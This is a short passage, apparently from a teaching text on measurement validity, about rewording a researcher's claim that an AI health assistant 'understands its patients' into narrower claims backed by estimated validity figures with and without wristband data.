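| It serves patients' interests | Nothing that she has collected | All five, with a reference that records interests |

If the assistant averages its two sources, and the raters' errors are unrelated to those of the wristband and the conversation, she should find a true validity of about 0.82 with the wristband data and 0.71 without it. Her first report said that the AI "understands its patients". In the new one, she could say that the assistant's reports follow patients' distress fairly closely, that they would be less accurate without wristbands, and that nobody has yet tested whether the assistant acts in the patients' interests.
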